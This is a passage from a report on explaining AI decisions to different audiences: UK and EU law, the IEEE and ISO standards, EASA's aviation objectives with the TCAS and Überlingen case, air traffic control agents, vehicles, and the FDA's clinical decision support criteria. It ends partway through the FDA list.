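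The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes this guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, and limits it to systems that process personal data. The ICO has been reviewing it since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In 2026 the ICO consulted on new guidance about automated decisions, which warns organizations against "overly-technical or complex explanations", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). An organization can still use the six types to plan its explanations, but the types are not settled UK law.

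### Levels that an assessor can check

Engineers have tried to make transparency testable by dividing it into levels. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE for autonomous systems, defined broadly enough to include medical diagnosis software and loan recommendations. The draft has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable) for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The final standard, 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2021), is still active.

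Winfield and colleagues illustrate the levels with abbreviated definitions for robots. A user manual meets level 1 for users, and an interactive visualization or simulation meets level 2. Level 3 requires a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 requires a "what would you do if…?" function. A designer can meet a higher user level without meeting the lower ones.

The investigator levels start with a recording of the robot's surroundings, then add a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs. Level 3 also requires a standard log format and a record of high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualizing the log.

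By these definitions, the diversion software gives the pilot a level 3 explanation. A pilot who could ask what would happen if Berlin's runway were dry would also have a level 4 explanation. The investigator's log and replay tool would be at about level 5. Recording the reasons for a decision can be difficult in a complex robot, but the diversion software uses a weighted sum, so it only has to save each term.

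The levels can be used to specify a system as well as to assess one. Winfield and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company requires levels 1 and 2 for users but not levels 3 and 4, because the robot has few behaviors and can indicate them with lights and sounds. It also records its reason for leaving out the higher levels. The airline should do the same, so that after an upgrade a later reader can check whether the reason still holds.

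An assessor decides whether a system meets a level by checking whether the required property is demonstrably present, which makes the standard practical. The draft defines transparency as honest information in a form meaningful to the stakeholder, so a deceptive "why?" button should fail. But an honest button whose answer most pilots misread under pressure might still pass, because the test doesn't measure what pilots do next. The template's pass criterion covers this case.

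A general claim of compliance with the standard also means little, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The diversion software could comply with only a manual. A buyer should ask which level a system reaches for each group.

The drafters disagreed about whether investigators need only a log or also an explanation that puts the data in context. The system generates that context itself, which could introduce errors or bias into the account of the accident. The investigator's column in the template therefore specifies raw values and a replay tool, so investigators can check any explanation against the data.

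ISO/IEC (2025) TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025, provides terms a team can use for the recipient, content and form fields. It covers approaches to explainability for stakeholders including users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects". It classifies explanation needs by properties such as the audience's expertise, the scope of the information, completeness and depth, and it lists numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive forms. The team still has to choose its own time limit and pass rate for the pilot.

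### What EU law owes the operator

Laws that apply across domains add recipients of the explanation whom a developer might overlook. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. A company that sells an antibiotic prompt to a hospital in the EU is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data.

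| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | The means to interpret, question and override the output | The same dates |
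| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with limited effect so far |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Person affected by an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Already applies |

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article doesn't specify a method or explicitly require an individual explanation for every output. A provider might meet the requirement with good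 documentation for one system but need to give case-by-case reasons for another.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, especially when the system provides recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is aimed in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

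The wording of the automation-bias provision gives some support to a provider who tries to meet it with an on-screen warning, because it requires that overseers be *enabled* to remain aware, not that they reject bad recommendations. But the simulator pilots had a warning too, so a developer who wants evidence that oversight works should give doctors a mixture of good and bad recommendations and count how many bad ones they reject.

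Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product laws listed in Annex I. The lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

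The later date applies to medical devices, which remain in the high-risk regime according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Whether a particular antibiotic prompt falls under that regime depends on how medical device law classifies the software.

The EU instead regulates AI in aircraft through aviation law, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, which excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. Diversion software intended to help pilots reach a safe runway would fit this definition more easily than software intended to save fuel, even if both used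 the same formula. None of these rules apply to the film recommender.

Under the amended Act, operators of a high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital buying software in 2026 should therefore require explanations in the contract, because it can't assume that the law will eventually force the supplier to add them.

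### What EU law owes the person affected

The hospital could fully meet its doctors' needs and still leave the patient without an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

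An explanation of the decision has to cover more than the software's output. If a bank employee rejects a loan after seeing a risk score, a list of the inputs that lowered the score explains only the score. The bank also has to explain how much the score counted and what else the employee considered. It can do so reliably only if it records the human part of the decision.

The right has large gaps. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a patient couldn't use it to ask about an antibiotic prompt regulated solely as a medical device. It also excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains.

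The starting date is uncertain in practice. Article 86 was not postponed, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, so people have formally had the right since then. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying the Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole Act rather than only the postponed part, so a literal reading would exempt many deployers from Article 86 too. For now, the GDPR is a more secure legal basis for seeking an explanation.

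The main authority on that right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that assessed her, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

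An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that the company disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. These disclosures resemble the investigator's column in the template.

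The Court of Justice instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision, so it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must give this explanation even when the system is complex.

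The Court suggested that the national court might accept a counterfactual explanation in a case like this one, meaning an account of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with a different address, if that were true. This could help her contest the decision even if she knew nothing about the formula.

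The phrase "actually applied" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Viennese court confirmed that the real profile differed from the disclosed one, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the real result. An equal-weighting explanation that did not account for the refusal would not be enough, however easy it was to understand.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by calling the algorithm a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets to the person affected was incompatible with this case-by-case balancing of interests. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the comparison scores the expert wanted.

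In the template, the recipient is a customer with no assumed expertise, and the action is contesting the refusal. The GDPR normally gives the company a month to answer. The ruling leaves the pass criterion to national courts, so a company still has to decide how to test whether customers can use its explanations.

The right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects, so it doesn't usually cover a recommendation that a doctor evaluates. But whether it applies depends on how people use the output. In its 2023 *SCHUFA Holding* judgment, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. If doctors at a hospital accept nearly every antibiotic prompt without considering it, a patient could try to argue that the prompt is an automated decision too.

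## What pilots, controllers and other transport operators need

EU law leaves AI in aircraft to aviation rules that regulators haven't finished writing. For now, the most detailed guidance on explaining a recommendation to a pilot or controller comes from EASA, whose concept paper on machine learning reached Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper sets numbered objectives for applicants, the companies that seek approval for a system. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a way for a company to show it has met the objective.

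EASA separates operational explainability, which is for the person using the system, from the explainability that engineers and investigators need. A pilot choosing between Hanover and Berlin needs the operational kind, and the amount needed depends on what the software is allowed to do.

### How the need changes with the level of automation

| Level | What the system does | One of EASA's examples | What the user needs explained |
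|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what the user perceives | A cockpit display that detects other traffic | Nothing beyond what existing interface rules require |
| 1B | Assists a decision | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A | Cooperates on tasks allocated in advance | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | What the system decided or did |
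| 2B | Collaborates on a shared goal and adapts its strategy | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue with it |
| 3A | Operates independently, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | Operates with no user at all | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

The need for explanations disappears at both ends of EASA's scale. At Level 1A, EASA assumes that the AI does not change the user's work. For example, pilots would use a display that picks out nearby aircraft better in the same way they used the old one. Existing certification rules already require cockpit designs that prevent crew errors as far as possible and help crews manage those that still occur. At Level 3B, there is no pilot or controller to receive an explanation.

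An investigator would still want to know what a fully autonomous aircraft had done. Under objective EXP-09, applicants should record enough data from the Level 1 and 2 systems that Issue 02 covers to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. The data should also show when communication between the system and its user failed, which may require images of what the user did at the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. The investigator's log for the diversion software therefore couldn't be stored only on the pilot's tablet.

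Level 1A's assumption that the AI leaves users' work unchanged deserves some suspicion. In another of EASA's examples, a tool uses AI to analyze climb profiles when a controller checks whether an aircraft can climb safely. If the tool reports no conflict and the controller approves the climb, the AI has influenced a decision without explaining anything. Controllers already use conventional tools this way, so EASA's treatment is consistent. But a learned model may fail in situations where the old tool didn't, and experience with the old tool won't teach controllers which situations those are. A developer who claims Level 1A should have evidence that users' work is unchanged.

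The diversion software is clearly Level 1B, since EASA's example of that level is almost the same product. If the software instead entered the route to Hanover into the flight computer unless the pilot objected, it would be Level 2. The pilot would then need to know about the change before the aircraft turned.

### What the explanation of a diversion has to contain

Under Objective EXP-10, the applicant should characterize the need to explain each output relevant to the user's task. This is more useful than a general promise to explain the system, because a single screen can contain several outputs. The red marking on Berlin's runway, for example, needs an explanation as much as the ranking does.

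Under EXP-11, explanations must be clear and unambiguous. EXP-12 sets the standard for relevance: the recipient must be able to use the explanation to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. An accurate account of the scoring that doesn't help a pilot judge Hanover would fail. EASA suggests six kinds of information that an explanation might include, which for the diversion software could be:

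- **Goal:** whether the software is looking for the safest airport or the cheapest acceptable one.
- **Background:** the assumptions and context behind the system's training or, for a hand-tuned formula, how the designers chose the weights.
- **Reasoning:** the steps or weights that put Hanover ahead of Berlin.
- **Context:** the facts the software considered, such as fuel, runway and weather.
- **Strategy:** any trade-off between risk, cost and operational needs.
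- **Sources:** where each fact came from, such as which weather report the software used.

Sources matter particularly in a cockpit with two pilots. If one pilot relies on the software's weather data and the other on a newer report, they may disagree about Berlin without realizing that their weather information differs.

EASA offers the six as examples, and no pilot could read all of them in 20 seconds. Pilots in the simulator interviews asked mainly about context and sources, so those should probably come first. The goal and background change little between flights, so training can cover them.

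EASA wants users to know which contextual elements the system analyzed so that they can consider the rest themselves, but its list of examples has one serious gap, because it doesn't include what the system left out. An applicant should add important omissions to the list, such as the notice about traffic in the airline's requirement.

### How much detail, and who can change it

Under EXP-13, the applicant should set an explanation's level of abstraction, or amount of detail, according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. EASA recognizes that a long explanation takes attention away from flying, while a very short one may leave the pilot unable to understand the recommendation. It favors concise explanations when time is short.

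EASA's treatment of trust is less convincing. It says that users who trust a system may accept fewer details, while users with little trust may ask for more. This is probably true, but it describes what users will accept rather than what they need. A pilot who trusts the diversion software too much is the most likely to overlook the traffic at Hanover, and giving that pilot less information would make the mistake easier to make. EASA acknowledges elsewhere that a good explanation can lower trust, for instance by warning of a malfunction.

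Under EXP-14, users who can customize explanations should be able to change the level of detail. The designer might set a default, the user might choose a level beforehand, or the system might adapt to the situation within fixed limits. For the diversion software, an airline could let pilots hide the subscores but not the notice about traffic. Automatic adaptation needs more care, because a pilot who has learned where to find the fuel figure shouldn't have to search for it during an emergency.

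EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid for each relevant output. This is arguably the most important objective, but EASA states it in one sentence and suggests no means of compliance. The recalculation in the airline's requirement would be enough to check explanations of the diversion formula, but explanations of a neural network would need other tests.

Two further objectives cover cases where a warning matters more than the reasons. EXP-18 requires training and instructions for handling alerts that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or that confidence in its output is low. EXP-19 requires the system to warn users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. For example, a pilot needs to know that Berlin's weather report is two hours old before reading how well Berlin scored on weather.

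### Before, during and after the decision

Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when an explanation will be available, considering how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation will affect operations. Under EXP-16, the user must be able to request an explanation or further details when needed.

EASA gives the example of an AI system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The system should tell the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice can also prevent startle, the brief disruption an unexpected event can cause. For a time-critical decision, however, EASA sees no benefit in explaining it in real time and allows the system to do so afterwards.

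The Hamburg pilot needs the short comparison at the same time as the ranking, because an explanation that arrives after the turn towards Hanover can't improve the choice. An airline might also let crews replay the ranking after landing, so they understand the software better before the next diversion.

Such a replay adds to what EASA calls latent explainability, the understanding of a system that users bring from training and use to work out the reasons for its outputs themselves. A pilot who knows that the software penalizes a missed criterion heavily can guess why Berlin dropped below Hanover without reading an explanation. EASA suggests that crews could also learn in advance how their airline has customized the system. A pilot who moves to an airline that gives more weight to passenger connections should know this before the software recommends a surprising airport.

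Latent explainability requires no reading in flight, but the explanation is the pilot's own inference, so it may be plausible and wrong. It can also become outdated if the supplier changes the weights. Users also don't always act on what they learn, as the warning to the simulator pilots showed. Pilots can learn from training how a system usually behaves, but a limitation that affects the current decision should also appear on the screen.

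### What is still only proposed

None of these objectives is binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft circulated for comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised machine learning. EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later.

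Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. Until then, a company building diversion software can use the objectives to plan its work, but can't be sure the final rules will keep the same wording or numbers.

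The proposal also excludes continuous learning during certified operations, according to EASA's account in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would have to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. EASA presents this as a general safety measure, but it also protects latent explainability, because crews can't rely on what they learned about a model if it keeps changing between flights. An airline can issue a training notice with each documented update.

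EASA (2026) then released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations where the user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, also describes a new Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyzes information without direct contact with a user.

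For Level 3, the post describes remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate technical system emulates a human monitor. Unlike a co-pilot who has followed the whole flight, a person who steps in after an alert may have been doing something else, so they need to know what is happening as well as why the system raised the alert.

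Ryan reports that EASA selected FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, as one of ten finalists in a competition with 50 submissions. The system helps crews organize information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It is named after a decision procedure many crews learn, in which they go through the facts, options and risks before deciding. Arranging the explanation in that order would let pilots use a habit they already have. The company says the software makes its reasoning traceable to the crew, but this claim about the design is not evidence that crews make better decisions with it.

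### TCAS, which gives orders without reasons

In the Halldale article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Yet pilots already obey the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which gives them no reasons for its instructions. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and works independently of air traffic control. If it detects a collision threat, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the crew has seconds to respond.

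TCAS uses conventional programmed rules, so engineers can trace an advisory even though the crew can't. This meets the association's demand for scrutiny without an explanation in the cockpit. The crew is justified in obeying because of testing, training and, above all, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, so that if one crew gets an advisory to climb, the other gets one to descend.

Coordination makes individual judgement dangerous, even good judgement. Suppose each crew follows its advisory with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, independently of the other crew. The aircraft move in opposite directions with probability

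p² + (1 − p)²

If each crew independently obeys its advisory 90% of the time, the chance that the two aircraft move in opposite directions is 82%. If both always obey, it is 100%. The model is crude because it ignores the possibility that a crew does nothing, but it shows why a pilot can't treat an advisory as a suggestion to weigh. Whether climbing is safe depends on what the other crew does, and the other crew is relying on the same rule.

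That rule failed over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. A controller in Zurich had noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev crew and a descent instruction to the 757 crew, who followed it.

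The Tupolev crew heard the conflicting instructions. The cockpit recording includes a remark that the system "says climb" and another that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and eight seconds before the collision TCAS issued a stronger instruction to increase their climb.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* quotes the immediate causes from the official report. Air traffic control didn't notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend and kept descending after TCAS told them to climb. The crew also didn't tell the controller about the TCAS advisory, so the controller was directing the aircraft without knowing that TCAS had given it the opposite order.

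The crew needed to know that TCAS had told the other aircraft to descend. An explanation from TCAS might not have helped unless it included that fact. The controller did give a reason for the order to descend: "expedite, I have crossing traffic", according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The reason was true, but it gave no grounds for descending instead of climbing.

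A display might have shown that fact, but the crew would still have needed to know which order to follow. Learmount reported in *Flight International* that Russian pilots and authorities gave controllers' commands precedence over TCAS, unlike practice in Western Europe and North America. The two crews therefore had incompatible assumptions about which order took priority. Pilots from several Western European operators told Learmount they would probably have followed the controller's two urgent instructions, even though they knew their procedures required the opposite. So better knowledge of the rule might not have been enough. Pilots have to practice obeying TCAS while a controller is telling them something else.

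FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization, says an advisory takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain. A rule like this justifies obedience in a way that no explanation could in a few seconds. A developer who wants to leave reasons out of an AI system on the same grounds should be able to show that users have no time to evaluate them, that tests cover the situations in which users must obey, and that everyone involved knows which instruction takes precedence. The diversion software doesn't qualify, because its pilot has minutes to decide.

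### What controllers ask about an AI controller

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than a crew facing a TCAS advisory, but they manage many aircraft at once. Their current tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI agents that could propose clearances, the instructions that change an aircraft's level or heading.

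Among these agents, Hawk is much closer than Falcon to the readable models that Rudin recommends. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules based on expert interviews, discussions with instructors and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, then adjusts them with an optimization algorithm to find safe and efficient plans.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents manage a simulated sector. When an agent was handling an aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that constrained the agent's plan. It also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The researchers chose these features after talking with controllers, and the features match how controllers already think about traffic.

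The highlighting let controllers diagnose a specific mistake. Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because another aircraft was catching up with it, but the other aircraft was only 12 knots faster, so it would gain one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers considered this "basically nothing" and judged Hawk too cautious. A statement that Hawk had applied its catch-up rule would have been just as faithful, but it wouldn't have shown them so quickly that the rule was a poor fit.

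Hawk's simple rules usually made it easier to interpret, but not always. Controllers couldn't understand why it kept giving headings to one aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They were puzzled because a competent colleague wouldn't have done this. The decision tree presumably contained the reason, but printing it wouldn't have made the decision any better. Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more information, but one found them "a lot to interpret". A display of every aircraft's future route may be accurate and still take too much attention from a controller responsible for the whole sector.

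Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency helps controllers decide whether to trust an agent but doesn't guarantee that they will. Controllers lost confidence when an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. They could also distrust a transparent and safe agent if it fell short of their professional standards. Such distrust is reasonable, but it would count as a failure if the requirement were to increase trust.

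The findings are preliminary. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part, and it has no comparison with controllers who watched the same agents without the displays. The participants observed the agents but didn't decide whether to accept a clearance, so the study can't show that explanations improve decisions. The study also can't separate the effect of seeing an agent's reasons from the effect of agreeing with its style. To do that, an experiment would have to vary the two independently, as the European MAHALO project's simulations with controllers aimed to do.

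### Plans that only look like plans

Falcon's magenta lines show the routes it has actually optimized, whereas Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance. Procter and colleagues note that controllers can still infer from Hawk's past clearances whether its behavior is consistent with having a plan. A controller who infers a plan may predict Hawk's next move correctly, but if traffic changes, Hawk may do something that the inferred plan would have ruled out.

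Project Bluebird intends to use EASA's objectives in its assurance argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on the project's simulated airspace, includes the claim that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. The simulator can present those plans as flight strips, the records controllers use to keep track of each aircraft. The paper proposes using human assessments of the agents' planning to meet EXP-17, EASA's objective on validity.

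Experienced controllers can tell whether a plan is sensible, and the strips show it in a form they know how to judge. But their approval doesn't show that the plan produced the clearances, because they could also approve strips generated after the fact. To test validity, developers should also check that the agent issues the clearances on its strips, and that changing the plan changes what the agent does.

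The human assessments are still valuable evidence of competence. Carvell and colleagues adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers, with about 30 practice exercises and a hidden set of test exercises. Instructors watch an agent control three half-hour simulations and grade it on competencies such as safety and planning. An assessor then reviews their reports, and the agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. To check whether instructors agree, the researchers mixed recordings of agents and human trainees across 19 scenarios and had at least seven instructors grade each one.

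On the course, NATS also teaches trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and to give instructions that will keep them apart even if no further instruction follows. A good explanation for a controller might therefore be "this climb stops 1,000 feet below the other aircraft", because the controller can check it at a glance and it reflects a professional standard.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a third agent, Mallard, designed around reasons of this kind. Mallard works in airspace with fixed GPS-guided lanes, so it chooses from a limited set of lanes, levels and speeds. When it predicts a conflict, it identifies the type and tries a standard strategy, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes. It then simulates the result with different winds, delayed pilot responses and 15 minutes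 without radio contact. If the change creates a conflict with another aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that too.

Each instruction is linked to the condition that triggers it and the maneuver it belongs to. A controller could therefore see that an aircraft will turn left once it is more than 5 nautical miles from another, and which conflict the turn resolves. The explanation comes from the process that made the decision, not from a separate account that could diverge from it. The evidence so far is limited to early walkthroughs with British controllers and tests on simplified scenarios. Hawk is a reason for caution here too, because controllers can recognize every tactic in a plan and still disagree with the choice.

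Developers of less readable agents are instead adding explanations to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a decision aid that learns through trial and error, with an explanation layer that its developers are still extending. Kent and colleagues object that such agents can issue streams of tiny heading and speed changes, which suit neither pilots nor voice radio. A plan that is hard to say over the radio will probably also be hard to explain to the controller.

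*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, found that developers mainly need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behavior. The controllers' questions fit this pattern. The review also found that telling users about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase acceptance, so a supplier has some reason to include a traffic warning even if it worries that the warning will put pilots off the diversion software.

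### Ships, drivers and passengers

A ship's navigator often has minutes to assess a collision risk, whereas TCAS has to resolve one in seconds, so there is time to show the navigator how an automated system interprets the situation. In an experiment with licensed navigators, van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that displays revealing more of a collision-avoidance system's reasoning improved situation awareness, meaning the navigators' grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Situation awareness is a better measure than whether navigators liked the display. But a navigator who understands the situation still has to intervene at the right moment, so a requirement should also test the timing of interventions.

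People in cars have much less training than pilots or controllers, and they may not be able to act. A driver prompted to take over from an automated car is in roughly the position of EASA's Level 3A supervisor, but may have only seconds to respond and no professional training. The driver needs to know what is ahead and what to do about it, and can learn why the software reached its limit after the car has stopped.

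Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested short spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard what the car was doing, such as "the car is braking". Others heard why, such as "obstacle ahead", and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

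The useful "why" message gave drivers a fact about the road that they could act on, not an account of the braking algorithm. The message drivers liked best wasn't the safest, so preference is a poor pass criterion. The experiment didn't include a full request for the driver to take over, so a developer would need to repeat it with drivers who had stopped paying attention.

A passenger in a fully automated car can't use an explanation such as "obstacle ahead" to drive better. The explanation might reassure the passenger or help them decide whether to ride again, so it is less urgent, but it still needs to be accurate. Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated rides in which some explanations contained errors. The errors reduced people's comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations, and their ratings of the car's driving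 ability, even though the driving was identical.

Those passengers may have been drawing a sensible inference. If a car's message says it is stopping for a pedestrian when there is only a traffic light, its perception may be faulty. But if a separate program writes the messages, the car may have detected the light correctly, and the passenger may have lost confidence in the wrong component. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a fluent, plausible message can hide a real perception error from the only person in the car.

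## What clinicians and patients need

A doctor choosing an antibiotic usually has more time than a driver facing an obstacle, and often has information about the patient that the software lacks. In the United States, the software may not count as a medical device if its developer tells doctors enough that they can use that time and information to review each recommendation for themselves.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosis and treatment, but Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

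### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Software has to meet all four of the law's criteria to qualify. The table applies them to the antibiotic prompt, assuming that all the patient's data come from the medical record.

| Criterion | What it requires | The antibiotic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or monitors, or patterns such as a heart tracing | Passes, because it uses reported results, such as a past culture |
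| 2. Medical information | The software displays, analyzes or prints information about the patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Probably passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | The software supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Uncertain, because it proposes a single drug |
| 4. Independent review | The professional can review the basis for the recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on it | Depends on what the prompt shows |

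Criterion 2 is in doubt because one input, the rate at which each hospital's cultures grow resistant bacteria, describes the hospital rather than the patient. The FDA accepts other medical information if evidence supports it and it has been independently verified as accurate and reliable. The developer should therefore document how it calculates each hospital's rate.

Criterion 3 is harder to satisfy. Software that outputs a list of treatment options passes, ranked or not, but software that outputs a single specific treatment fails. On a literal reading, a prompt that names only ceftriaxone fails even though the doctor can override it. However, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. It gives a very similar example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional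 to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospitalizations and previous antibiotics.

A promise not to enforce the rules protects a developer less than an exclusion from them. It's also debatable whether ceftriaxone is the only appropriate option when the doctor has just ordered something else. A cautious developer could list several suitable drugs instead. The guidance allows a guideline-based list of orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms, provided that it also meets Criterion 4. But the hospital trial tested a single proposal that doctors could accept with one click, so its results may not apply to a list.

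### What a doctor needs in order to review a recommendation

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers supply:

- **intended use:** the software's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
- **inputs:** the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be;
- **method:** a plain-language account of the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modeling or machine learning;
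- **data:** enough about the underlying data for doctors to judge whether they represent their own patients;
- **validation results:** what clinical studies found, including any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely;
- **patient-specific knowns and unknowns:** the relevant facts about this patient, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

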